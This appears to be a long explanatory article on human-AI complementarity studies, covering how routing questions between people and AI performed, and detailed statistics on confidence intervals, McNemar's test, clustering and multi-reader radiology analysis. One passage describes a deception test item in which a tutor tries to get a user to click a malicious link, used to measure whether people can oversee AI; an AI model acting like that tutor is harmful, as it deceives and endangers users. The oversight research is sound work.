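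| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Puzzles and other reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting questions into subtasks helped with factual questions that combine several facts, because a person can look up each fact independently. The improvement on long texts is weak evidence of people's contribution, since they received only 0.5% of those subtasks and the final score only matched the AI's. On the science questions, the parts depended on each other, and the AI sometimes answered every part confidently but wrongly.

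The deception tasks failed because the AI split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question it had to answer about the conversation. It turned one conversation, in which a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, into ten subtasks about gardening. None of them involved judging whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered them all correctly and still had no influence on the verdict.

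Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried improved versions of both methods on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems. They gave people up to three suggested answers in random order, without showing the AI's confidence. They also had the AI explain how each subtask related to the overall question.

Both methods made people's mistakes more like the AI's. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong, people's majority vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with suggested answers. When Gemini 3 Flash was wrong, the vote was right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with subtasks. Help raised accuracy on the questions that the AI got right, but routing a question to a person improves on the AI only if the person is right when the AI is wrong. With subtasks, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but they corrected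 fewer of the AI's errors.

These figures may exaggerate the harm. Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. The assistants also could not search the web, whereas the AI systems tested alone could on the factual and cultural questions. Suggested answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points on the factual questions, but this may be due more to poor suggestions than to the method.

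### Why the gains differed

All three studies included factual questions, so the results on those questions help us tell the possible reasons apart. In the table, "people" means an unaided majority vote.

| Study and AI | AI alone | People | Gain over the AI from the best routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, trained Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.7% | 80.6% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 86.7% | 69.4% | 1.6 points |
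| Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 5.0 points |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 80.4% | 0.4 points |

The gain was 1.6 points in the Google DeepMind study and 0.4 points across all of Xu and colleagues' sources, partly because the types of task differed. On factual questions alone, the gain was the same in both studies, although it amounted to only three questions in the later study. Ordinary people can check facts online, but searching helps less with a logic puzzle or a chemistry problem.

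How much routing helps also depends on the AI. Shi and colleagues tested two models using the same questions and the same people's answers. Routing added 5 points to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and almost nothing to Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model. Gemini 3 Flash made about half as many errors, and people could correct fewer of them, so even perfect routing would have added only 4 points, compared with 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

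Poor confidence scores explain the failure on the deception tasks but not all of the other failures. Across Xu and colleagues' sources, the best confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.81, so it was reasonably good at picking out the AI's errors. But people also struggled with those questions. On the least certain ones, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 35.2% of the time. In the Google DeepMind study, people had an 11-point lead over the AI on the uncertain sentences, and better calibration would not have given Xu and colleagues' participants such a lead.

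Similar accuracy between people and the AI doesn't guarantee a large gain from routing either. In Shi and colleagues' study, people scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3% over all the questions. People were right and Claude was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so perfect routing would have scored 78.0%. On the held-out questions, the actual routing rules raised accuracy from 67.0% to at most 68.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash, one of the trained rules never chose people.

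Shi and colleagues also report that routing scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better single source (the person or the AI, whichever did better on each dataset) over 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. This does not contradict the one-point gain over Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the comparison is different, and an organisation would not know in advance which source would do better. The routing rules also had some help from hindsight, because the average uses the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination.

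Many of the missed corrections were cases where the AI was confidently wrong. When Shi and colleagues asked whether a household robot should carry out various tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer every time on 39 unsafe tasks that people correctly refused. A rule that sends cases to people only when the AI's answers differ between runs would leave all 39 with the AI.

Another way to assign cases is by the content of the question. Shi and colleagues gave a language model a list of the kinds of question on which people had done better in the earlier study, and asked it to choose who should answer each new question. On average, this scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that was not significant. It gained 4.6 points on one set of deception questions but lost 6.9 on questions about culture. The patterns Xu and colleagues had found in people's and the AI's mistakes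 did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

Differences between the raters are harder to assess. All three studies recruited online workers through the same company, Prolific, but the Google DeepMind study had more votes per question than the other two, which used about three. The number of votes can change a result. Shi and colleagues had compared about seven unaided ratings per factual question with three assisted ones. They found that this had reversed the apparent effect of assistance, and they removed the extra ratings. None of the studies tested experts, who might have beaten the AI on the science questions where ordinary people could not. Rishub Jain helped lead all three studies, so other research groups have yet to try to replicate these gains.

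## Why overlapping confidence intervals do not settle a comparison

Two scores with overlapping confidence intervals may or may not differ significantly. In the newsroom, the 95% intervals for the team and the AI overlapped slightly, yet the four-point difference between their scores was statistically significant.

Suppose the newspaper tests another AI alone on 1,000 claims and a team on a separate 1,000. The AI gets 80% right and the team gets 84%. The AI's 95% interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5% and the team's from 81.7% to 86.3%, so they overlap by about 0.8 points. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. This excludes zero, so the team's lead is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

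### Two thresholds and a right-angled triangle

A 95% interval has two arms, one on either side of the score, each 1.96 standard errors (SE) long. The two intervals overlap if the team's lead is smaller than one arm of each placed end to end:

T − A < 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_T).

The lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times its own standard error:

T − A > 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_T²).

The significance test requires a smaller lead than the overlap check because it combines the two standard errors differently. The standard errors here are 1.26 and 1.16 points. The overlap check adds them, which gives 2.42 points. The significance test uses the standard error of the difference, which is 1.72 points. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are the two standard errors, so it is always less than their sum. In this example, leads between 3.4 and 4.8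 points are significant even though the intervals overlap, and the team's lead of 4 points is in that range.

The standard errors combine in this way because the two samples are separate. Chance may lower the AI's score and raise the team's, which exaggerates the lead, but it is just as likely to move both scores in the same direction, in which case the errors partly cancel. Adding the standard errors would be right only if an unlucky sample for the AI always came with an equally lucky one for the team.

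*Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals* (Maghsoodloo and Huang, 2010) reports that Schenker and Gentleman made the geometric argument in 2001. *Overlapping Confidence Intervals and Statistical (In)Significance* (Yasenov, 2022) repeats their example of two proportions, 56% and 44%, each with a standard error of 3.5 points. The two intervals overlap between 49% and 51%, yet the interval for the difference runs from 2 to 22 points.

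Overlap doesn't show that a difference is significant either. The next table repeats the newspaper's results alongside the same scores from a smaller test.

| | 1,000 claims each | 300 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% | 75.5% to 84.5% |
| Team, 84% | 81.7% to 86.3% | 79.9% to 88.1% |
| Overlap | 0.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Lead needed to separate the intervals | 4.8 points | 8.7 points |
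| Lead needed for significance | 3.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.72 points | 3.13 points |
| z (difference divided by its standard error) | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.6 to 7.4 points | −2.1 to 10.1 points |

The intervals overlap in both columns, but only the larger test gives a significant result.

A researcher who waits for the intervals to separate will miss many real differences. Suppose the true scores are 80% and 84%, with 1,000 claims for each arrangement. Maghsoodloo and Huang's formulas imply that a proper test would find a significant difference about 64% of the time, but the intervals would separate only about 33% of the time. The newspaper would need about 1,800 claims for each arrangement to raise that 33% to 64%.

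### Judging significance by eye

How much two intervals overlap is more informative than whether they overlap. If both scores have the same standard error, s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of its score, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s. When the intervals just touch, the scores differ by 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. Dividing that by the standard error of the difference gives z = 2.77, for a p-value of about 0.006. Touching intervals are therefore much stronger evidence of a difference than the usual 0.05 standard requires.

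Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. Suppose the estimates are independent and each has a standard error of s. Each interval extends 1.96s on either side of its estimate, so the intervals overlap whenever the estimates are less than 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is about 1.41s, so the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. At that point the intervals still overlap by 1.15s, which is 59% of the distance from an estimate to the end of its interval.

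In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) turned this arithmetic into a rule for reading graphs. The p-value is about 0.05 or less if two 95% intervals overlap by no more than half the average arm, and about 0.01 or less if they don't overlap. The rule is accurate enough when each sample has at least ten members and neither arm is more than twice as long as the other. Cumming (2008) added two more benchmarks in a follow-up paper.

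| Position of the two 95% intervals | p-value by the rule | p-value with equal standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of one full arm | about 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Overlap of half an arm | about 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Just touching | about 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Gap of half an arm | about 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Cumming also tested the rule on percentages, the kind of score most human-AI experiments report. With sample sizes from 2 to 100,000, an overlap of half an arm nearly always gave a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05 if the lengths of the two overlapping arms met the same condition.

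In the newspaper's larger test, the intervals overlap by 0.8 points, about a third of an arm, so the p-value should be between 0.01 and 0.05. In the smaller test, they overlap by slightly more than one arm, which suggests a p-value of about 0.2. Both estimates agree with the calculated values. The estimates would not be valid if the AI and the team had judged the same claims, because separate intervals don't reflect the correlation between the two sets of answers.

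Touching intervals are weaker evidence of a difference when one is much wider than the other. Maghsoodloo and Huang calculate a p-value of 0.009 for touching intervals if one standard error is twice the other, 0.021 if it is five times as large and 0.032 if it is ten times as large. In the triangle, when one short side is tiny, the two short sides together are hardly longer than the longest side. In the extreme case where one of the numbers has no sampling error, such as a contract's requirement that the team be 85% accurate, checking whether the team's interval includes 85% is a proper test.

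### Decision tasks and creation tasks

Two confidence intervals can nearly touch even when the evidence for a difference is strong. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the interval for the pooled result on decision tasks ended at −0.10 and the one for creation tasks began at −0.09, but the reported p-value for the difference was 0.006. Calculating the p-value from the two intervals alone, treating them as independent, gives 0.007.

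The whole interval for decision tasks is below zero, while the interval for creation tasks includes zero. That contrast is a poor reason to believe that the two kinds of task differ. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* explains why with two equally effective drugs, each compared with a placebo in a separate study that has a 50% chance of detecting the benefit. Half the time, exactly one study will find a significant benefit, and a careless reader will conclude that one drug is better. In the same way, an AI may significantly outscore unaided people while a team does not, even though the AI is not significantly better than the team. Researchers have to compare the AI and the team directly.

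### Other ways to draw the comparison

Some researchers shorten their intervals so that two of them just touch when p = 0.05. If both averages have the same standard error, s, they are 2.77s apart at p = 0.05. Each interval must then extend half that distance, about 1.39s, on either side of its average, which makes it an 83.4% confidence interval. In simulations for *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 84% intervals matched a 0.05 test most closely in almost every scenario where the averages differed. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, a report on experiments with dice, draws its error bars this way.

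Cumming objects that readers will mistake such bars for 95% intervals and think the scores are more precise than they are. The right confidence level also depends on the ratio of the two standard errors. Maghsoodloo and Huang give 85.6% when one standard error is twice the other and 90.4% when it is five times the other, so a graph with several scores may need a different level for each pair.

Cumming also describes Sall's method, which works whatever the lengths of the arms. Each score is the centre of a circle whose radius is one arm of its 95% interval. If the circles cross at right angles, p = 0.05. The two radii that meet at a crossing point are then the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the distance between the scores. If the circles overlap more than this, the difference is not significant.

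The most direct solution is to plot the difference with its own confidence interval, as Cumming and Finch recommend. Readers can then see whether the interval includes zero and how large or small the difference might plausibly be. When two independent scores have intervals of similar width, the interval for their difference is about 1.4 times as wide as either one.

### Three kinds of error bar

Graphs usually show uncertainty as an *error bar*, a line extending above and below the score. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007) warn in *Error bars in experimental biology* that researchers use the same line to show different quantities. Suppose 25 fact-checkers working with an AI average 84%, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

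| Error bar | Length of one arm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 points | How far individual fact-checkers typically are from the group's average |
| Standard error | 2 points | How far the group's average typically is from the true average |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.1 points | A range built by a method that captures the true average 95% of the time |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here 10/√25. Recruiting more fact-checkers makes it smaller but leaves the standard deviation about the same. The 95% interval is roughly twice as wide as the standard error bar if the group has at least ten people. In a group of three, it is about four times as wide, because three people give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

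Readers who mistake standard error bars for confidence intervals see differences that the data don't support. When standard error bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16. The gap between the bars must be about one standard error for p = 0.05 and about two for p = 0.01, according to Cumming and Finch's rule.

Readers can't judge significance from standard deviation bars unless they also know the sample size. If two groups average 81% and 84%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, their bars mostly overlap. With 25 people in each group, the p-value is about 0.3. With 400 in each, it is below 0.0001, although the bars look the same.

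### How researchers read error bars

Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, tested whether scientists know these rules. They invited scientists who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars. They asked participants to adjust the graph until the averages were just significantly different at p = 0.05, and received 473 usable responses.

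On average, respondents placed the averages too far apart when the bars were 95% confidence intervals (p = 0.009) and too close together when the bars were standard errors (p = 0.109). R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012) reports these figures and adds that respondents from all three disciplines did equally badly.

The two mistakes probably have the same cause. For bars of equal length and large samples, respondents on average left the confidence intervals overlapping by about a tenth of an arm, when the right answer was nearly six tenths. They left the standard error bars about a quarter of a standard error apart, when the right answer was about three quarters. In both cases the bars were close to touching, as they would be if many respondents applied the same rule to both kinds of bar. Belia and colleagues also conclude that many researchers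 don't adequately distinguish the two kinds and don't realise that it matters whether the averages come from separate groups or from repeated measurements.

Published papers contain the same mistake. Cumming writes that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health science journals that treated touching intervals as the boundary of significance. Cumming and Finch call this a misconception, citing Wolfe and Hanley (2002) among others. *Statistics Done Wrong* mentions a survey that found most climate science papers comparing two groups with error bars judged significance by eye and got it wrong. A guide for ecologists, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, still lists the overlap rule among false interpretations.

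Students often misunderstand even a single confidence interval. Fidler (2006), in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*, asked 180 psychology and ecology students to choose a description of a confidence interval from a list. Only 22% correctly chose plausible values for the population's average, and 19% chose the range of individual scores. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed that a graph didn't specify which kind of error bar it used.

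### When separate intervals can mislead

If two correctly computed 95% intervals around independent scores do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level, because the margin of error for the difference is smaller than the two scores' margins added together. Researchers can therefore use non-overlap as a strict test. The neuroscience paper *Multisensory integration of stimulus-driven and goal-driven signals during urgent saccadic choices* calls two values "decidedly different" only if their 95% intervals don't overlap. In its numerical experiments, touching intervals gave p-values between 0.01 and 0.001. This test is a reasonable shortcut as long as nobody treats overlapping pairs as equal.

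But the p-value applies to one comparison chosen in advance. The ten groups of raters in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment form 45 possible pairs. If ten such groups were equally accurate and had equally wide intervals, the intervals of the highest and lowest groups would still fail to overlap in about 15% of experiments. A reader who picked that pair from the graph would wrongly conclude that the two groups differed in accuracy.

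For graphs with many comparisons, Cumming suggests p < 0.01 as an informal standard. Intervals that don't overlap already meet roughly that standard, so it would not be strict enough for ten groups, which form 45 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value of about 0.001 for each pair. By Cumming's benchmarks, that takes a gap between the two intervals of about half an arm, where an arm is the distance from the estimate to one end of its interval.

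A gap between error bars also means little if the researchers computed the bars wrongly. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux give the example of a scientist testing whether deleting a gene changes the length of mice's tails. Measuring one mutant mouse and one normal mouse 20 times each would produce very short error bars. These would show only how precisely the scientist can measure a tail, because one mouse of each type can't show how much tail length varies between mice. Researchers who count repeated runs of a language model as new cases get misleadingly short bars for the same reason.

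The usual formula for a percentage's standard error also fails near 100%, which matters more as AI systems improve. If an AI gets all 100 test cases right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. A team that gets 96 of another 100 cases right has an interval from 92.2% to 99.8%, so the intervals don't overlap and the AI appears significantly better. Yet Fisher's exact test, which suits such small error counts, gives p = 0.12. The Wilson method, which works better near 0% and 100%, gives the AI an interval from 96.3% to 100%, which overlaps the team's.

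## Comparisons on the same cases and with repeated reviewers

The rules for reading two separate confidence intervals assume that the team and the AI answered different samples of cases. In most human-AI experiments, they answer the same cases, so a hard batch lowers both scores, and much of the chance variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Most experiments also have each reviewer judge many cases, which adds uncertainty because 1,000 answers from ten people carry less information than 1,000 answers from 1,000 people.

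### The covariance term

For any two scores,

Var(T − A) = Var(T) + Var(A) − 2 Cov(T, A).

The variance is the square of the standard error, and the covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together from one sample to the next. With separate samples the covariance is zero, which leaves the formula for independent groups. With shared cases, the standard error of the difference is

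√(SE_T² + SE_A² − 2r × SE_T × SE_A),

where r is the correlation between the team's and the AI's results, each scored case by case as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions. He calls the gain in precision "free", since it needs no extra data. His worked example understates it, though. He says that a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable models cuts the variance of the difference by a third, but his own formula gives a half.

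The standard error of the newsroom's four-point loss depends heavily on r. If the loss came from 40 introduced errors and no corrections, r is 0.85 and the standard error is 0.6 points. If it came from 140 introduced errors and 100 corrections, r is almost zero and the standard error is 1.5 points, the same as for two separate samples. The scores are identical in both cases, so nobody can calculate the right interval from the scores alone. If the team and the AI disagreed more often than in the second case, r would be negative and the interval would be wider than for separate samples.

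### McNemar's test

When every answer is either right or wrong, the paired calculation reduces to two counts. Let C be the number of corrections and E the number of introduced errors. (Textbooks usually call them b and c.) *McNemar's test* uses

z = (C − E) / √(C + E).

This is like testing whether a coin is fair. If the team and the AI were equally accurate, each case that only one of them got right would be equally likely to be a correction or an introduced error. With C corrections and E introduced errors, the two counts would typically differ by about √(C + E). Cases that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the comparison, however many there are.

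On the newspaper's harder set of 1,000 claims, the AI alone scored 80%. The better reviewer corrected 60 errors and introduced 40, bringing the team to 82%. The two separate intervals, 77.5% to 82.5% for the AI and 79.6% to 84.4% for the team, overlap heavily, and a test that treats the samples as independent gives p = 0.25. McNemar's test, which takes into account that both were scored on the same claims, gives z = 20/√100 = 2.0 and p = 0.046. The other reviewer corrected 60 errors and introduced 80, lowering accuracy by two points. That change is the same size, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.09 because the reviewer and the AI disagreed on more claims.

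With few disagreements, the square-root formula is inaccurate, and researchers should calculate the coin-tossing probability exactly. Four corrections and no introduced errors give p = 0.125, and any other mixture with the same net gain gives a higher value. A significant result requires a net gain of at least six. The best routing rule in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* beat the AI by four questions out of 952, so no pattern of disagreements could have made that gain significant.

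Two totals can also be nearly equal when many individual results change, because the changes can cancel out. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares one AI's answers with labels that pathology readers gave under two labelling conditions. Agreement was 54.66% in one condition and 54.73% in the other. Yet in 19.6% of the 5,188 pairs of reader and labelled item, or about 1,018 pairs, the AI agreed with the reader in only one condition.

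### The fact-checking gain, reworked

The routing result from Google DeepMind is a good test of these methods because its separate intervals make the finding look weaker than Jain and colleagues reported. On 1,918 sentences, the AI alone scored 87.7% (86.2% to 89.2%) and routing scored 89.3% (87.9% to 90.7%). The intervals overlap by more than a percentage point, and a test that ignores the pairing gives p = 0.12.

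But the two arrangements could differ only on the 280 sentences that went to people, where the people's majority vote got about 30 more right than the AI. McNemar's test also needs the number of disagreements, which Jain and colleagues do not give, but the accuracies on those sentences, 71.3% for people and 60.5% for the AI, limit what it could be. The majority vote was wrong on about 80 sentences and the AI on about 110. The number of disagreements is highest if they were never wrong on the same sentence.

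| Assumption | Corrections | Introduced errors | p-value | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples (wrong here) | – | – | 0.12 | −0.4 to 3.6 points |
| Errors on the 280 are independent | 79 | 49 | 0.008 | 0.4 to 2.7 points |
| No errors on the 280 coincide | 110 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.2 to 3.0 points |

These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, so they could be off by one or two. The gain is still significant at the 0.05 level under the least favourable pattern the scores allow. If people and the AI tended to fail on the same sentences, there would be fewer disagreements and the p-value would be below 0.008.

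Jain and colleagues used a regression that allows for some sentences being harder than others, which gave p = 0.012 for the whole set. A similar regression on the 280 routed sentences gave p = 0.006. McNemar's test would give the same p-value for both, because it uses only disagreements and the other 1,638 sentences contribute none.

The pairing accounts only for sampling error. None of these p-values reflects the fact that the threshold was chosen on the same sentences, so they still overstate the evidence.

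### Ten reviewers and a thousand claims

McNemar's test treats each case as independent evidence. That is reasonable for a rule or an algorithm, but people carry their habits from one case to the next. For example, a fact-checker who distrusts the AI will repeatedly overturn its correct verdicts.

Suppose ten fact-checkers produced the 82% score on the harder claims, each judging a different 100. Their net gains over the AI, in claims, were 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1, 0, −2, −3 and −5, which add up to the 20 extra correct verdicts that gave p = 0.046. For a newspaper that wants to know whether fact-checkers in general improve on this AI, the sample is ten fact-checkers. Their average gain is 2 points with a standard error of 1.45, so the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points and p is about 0.20. The interval from McNemar's test just excluded zero because the test assumed the reviewers differed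 only by chance.

Statisticians summarise the loss of information with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of equal size m,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike results from the same cluster are. If ρ is 0, clustering makes no difference. If ρ is 1, all the answers from one reviewer amount to a single answer. The ten fact-checkers' gains varied about 2.1 times as much as chance would produce, so their 1,000 verdicts were worth about 470 independent ones. The ρ behind this is only 0.011. A correlation that small looks negligible, but the formula multiplies it by 99.

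The same caution applies to the counts that Campagner and colleagues tabulated from medical studies. In the knee MRI study, 203 corrections and 249 introduced errors give z = −2.16 and p = 0.03 if all decisions are independent. A design effect of 1.22 would raise p above 0.05. If each radiologist had made 100 of the decisions, a ρ of 0.0022 would produce that design effect.

Cases can also form clusters, as when a reading test has several questions about one passage or a translated test has the same question in several languages. Miller calculated standard errors for results from Anthropic's models on three such tests, with and without accounting for the clusters.

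| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error allowing for groups | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP carry about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. The two reading tests differ greatly, so no standard correction applies, and researchers have to estimate the effect from their own data.

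Clustering by reviewer is probably a small problem in the fact-checking study. Jain and colleagues used at most 28 ratings from each of 475 people, spread over all 1,918 sentences, which works out to roughly three per person on the 280 sentences that mattered. Clustering would be a much bigger problem in a study that used the same number of ratings from 20 people.

Clustering does not always widen a confidence interval. If the same reviewers work both with and without the AI, a generally skilled reviewer raises both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that skill and leaves the variation in how much each reviewer gains from the AI. When the team is compared with the AI alone, reviewer skill does not cancel out, because it affects only the team's score.

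### Mixed-effects models

Averaging each reviewer's results, as with the ten fact-checkers, works only when every reviewer has different cases. When several reviewers judge the same cases, a misleading claim will fool many of them at once, so the results cluster by case as well as by reviewer.

A *mixed-effects model* handles both. For right-or-wrong answers, a common version is

log odds of a right answer = α + β × (arrangement) + u(case) + v(reviewer).

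Here β is the effect of interest, such as the difference between the team and the AI. The terms u and v are *random intercepts* for each case's difficulty and each reviewer's skill, which the model treats as draws from two bell curves. Effects that the researchers want to estimate for their own sake, like β, are *fixed*. The fracture-detection trial protocol *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* treats readers and X-rays as random and the AI's help as fixed.

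The size of β in such models can mislead readers. Jain and colleagues' estimate of 0.413 for routing means that routing multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.51 (the *odds ratio*). The raw scores of 89.3% and 87.7% give an odds ratio of only 1.17. Both ratios are correct. The model's ratio applies to a sentence of a given difficulty, while the raw ratio averages over all the sentences, including many so easy or so hard that routing could not change the result. Model estimates are therefore usually larger than raw ones, by a fairly steady factor on the log scale. In this study the factor was about 2.6 for routing and 2.7 for people alone.

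Second, a random intercept lets some reviewers be better than others overall, but assumes that the AI helps each of them equally. If the AI helps some reviewers and hurts others, the model also needs a *random slope*, which lets the AI's effect vary by reviewer. Leaving it out can make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that McNemar's test failed with the ten fact-checkers.

### The methods of radiology

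Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, since they often need to know whether a new kind of scan helps doctors in general. In a *multi-reader multi-case* study, several radiologists each judge many patients' scans. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design to evaluate imaging products before they go on sale. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes the typical study as having 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 patients with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it.

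Readers usually give each patient a suspicion score, and the measure of accuracy is the *AUC* (another name for the AUROC), here the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Since this is one number per reader and not a string of right and wrong answers, McNemar's test does not apply. Most researchers use the *Obuchowski–Rockette method*. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out its model for the score of reader j under arrangement i:

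score = overall average + effect of arrangement i + skill of reader j + (extra effect of arrangement i on reader j) + error.

The fourth term is the random slope. The errors are correlated, because everyone reads the same patients. Let V be the variance of that fourth term and S the variance of the error. Three covariances describe the shared luck: Cov₁ between one reader's two errors under different arrangements, Cov₂ between two readers under the same arrangement, and Cov₃ between two readers under different arrangements. For J readers, the model implies that the variance of the average difference between two arrangements is

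(2/J) × [V + S − Cov₁ + (J − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)].

Adding readers shrinks most of this variance but leaves 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃), which comes from the particular patients sampled. Adding patients shrinks S and the covariances but leaves 2V/J, which comes from the particular readers sampled. A study therefore cannot make up for a shortage of one by adding more of the other.

Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They used its results to plan a new study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. The new study would need 134 patients with eight readers, or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

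*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI assistance. It divided 61 readers and 360 scans into six groups. Each reader judged their group's 60 scans twice, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The average AUC was 0.916 with AI (0.893 to 0.938) and 0.882 without it (0.854 to 0.910). These confidence intervals overlap, and treating the two averages as independent gives p = 0.06. The proper analysis, which accounts for the same people reading the same scans, put the gain at 0.033 (0.018 to 0.049) with p < 0.001. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two averages.

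For right-or-wrong decisions, researchers can apply the Obuchowski–Rockette method to each reader's percentage of correct answers or fit a mixed-effects model to the individual answers. Some studies use both methods, such as *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, which used Obuchowski–Rockette for AUC and a mixed-effects model for accuracy.

### New cases, new reviewers or both

The right analysis depends on what the result is meant to predict. A hospital with five radiologists who will all stay may only want to know how they will do on future patients. It can treat the radiologists as fixed and the patients as random. A company that plans to sell its software to hundreds of hospitals needs a result that holds for new radiologists as well as new patients.

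Hillis and Schartz show that a study needs fewer patients when its conclusion is narrower. With five readers, the planned MRI study needs 213 patients for a conclusion that covers new readers and new patients, 166 for one that covers new readers but only the patients studied, and 126 for one that covers only those five readers. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. They add that researchers too often publish studies without stating which populations their conclusions cover.

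The inventory game studied by Baek and colleagues had 69 players but only three products, each with one fixed history of demand and deliveries. The analysis grouped results by player and calculated p-values by resampling players, so its conclusion that teams beat both members applies to new players of those three games, but not necessarily to other products. The stricter baseline is the better of each player's own score and the language model's. If the three products are treated as a sample from all the products a shop might stock, the average gain over that baseline is 0.019, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.09, and recruiting another 1,000 players would hardly narrow that interval.

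Similarly, when Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, their model for overall accuracy had a random intercept for each rater but none for each sentence. The finding that search results and quotes helped (p = 0.023) therefore applies to new raters on the same 280 sentences. The p-value does not show whether the finding holds for other sentences on which the AI is unsure.

### An AI that is a single system

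Experiments usually test many people and one AI. There is no population of AIs to generalise to, so the natural choice is to treat the AI as fixed and apply the conclusion only to that version. Another model may give a different result even with the same people and questions, as Shi and colleagues found with routing. The variance formula at the start of this section still applies. The team's variance includes sampling variation in both reviewers and cases, the AI's includes only variation in cases, and the covariance comes from the cases they share.

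A language model can give different answers to the same question, which adds a second source of random variation. Researchers can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the variance of its score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Baek and colleagues ran their model 100 times on each of three products, which gives a precise score for those products but doesn't show how the model would do on others.

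Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls its randomness, to zero makes its answers repeatable, but Miller shows that this changes the system being tested and can even increase the variation between questions. Taking a majority vote over many runs also changes the system. The "AI alone" in the fact-checking study was a vote over about 33 usable runs per sentence, so its 87.7% is the score of the vote, not of a single run.

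Medical studies often collect the data needed to compare the team with the AI alone but don't test the difference. In the prostate study, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.947 (0.927 to 0.968), against 0.916 for readers who used it. Twilt and colleagues note that the AI scored higher but report p-values only for the comparison between assisted and unassisted readers. Treating the AI's and the assisted readers' results as independent gives a p-value just under 0.05, and the correct value is probably lower because both judged the same scans. So there is fairly good evidence that the readers did worse than the AI they were using, even though the published confidence intervals overlap and seem inconclusive.

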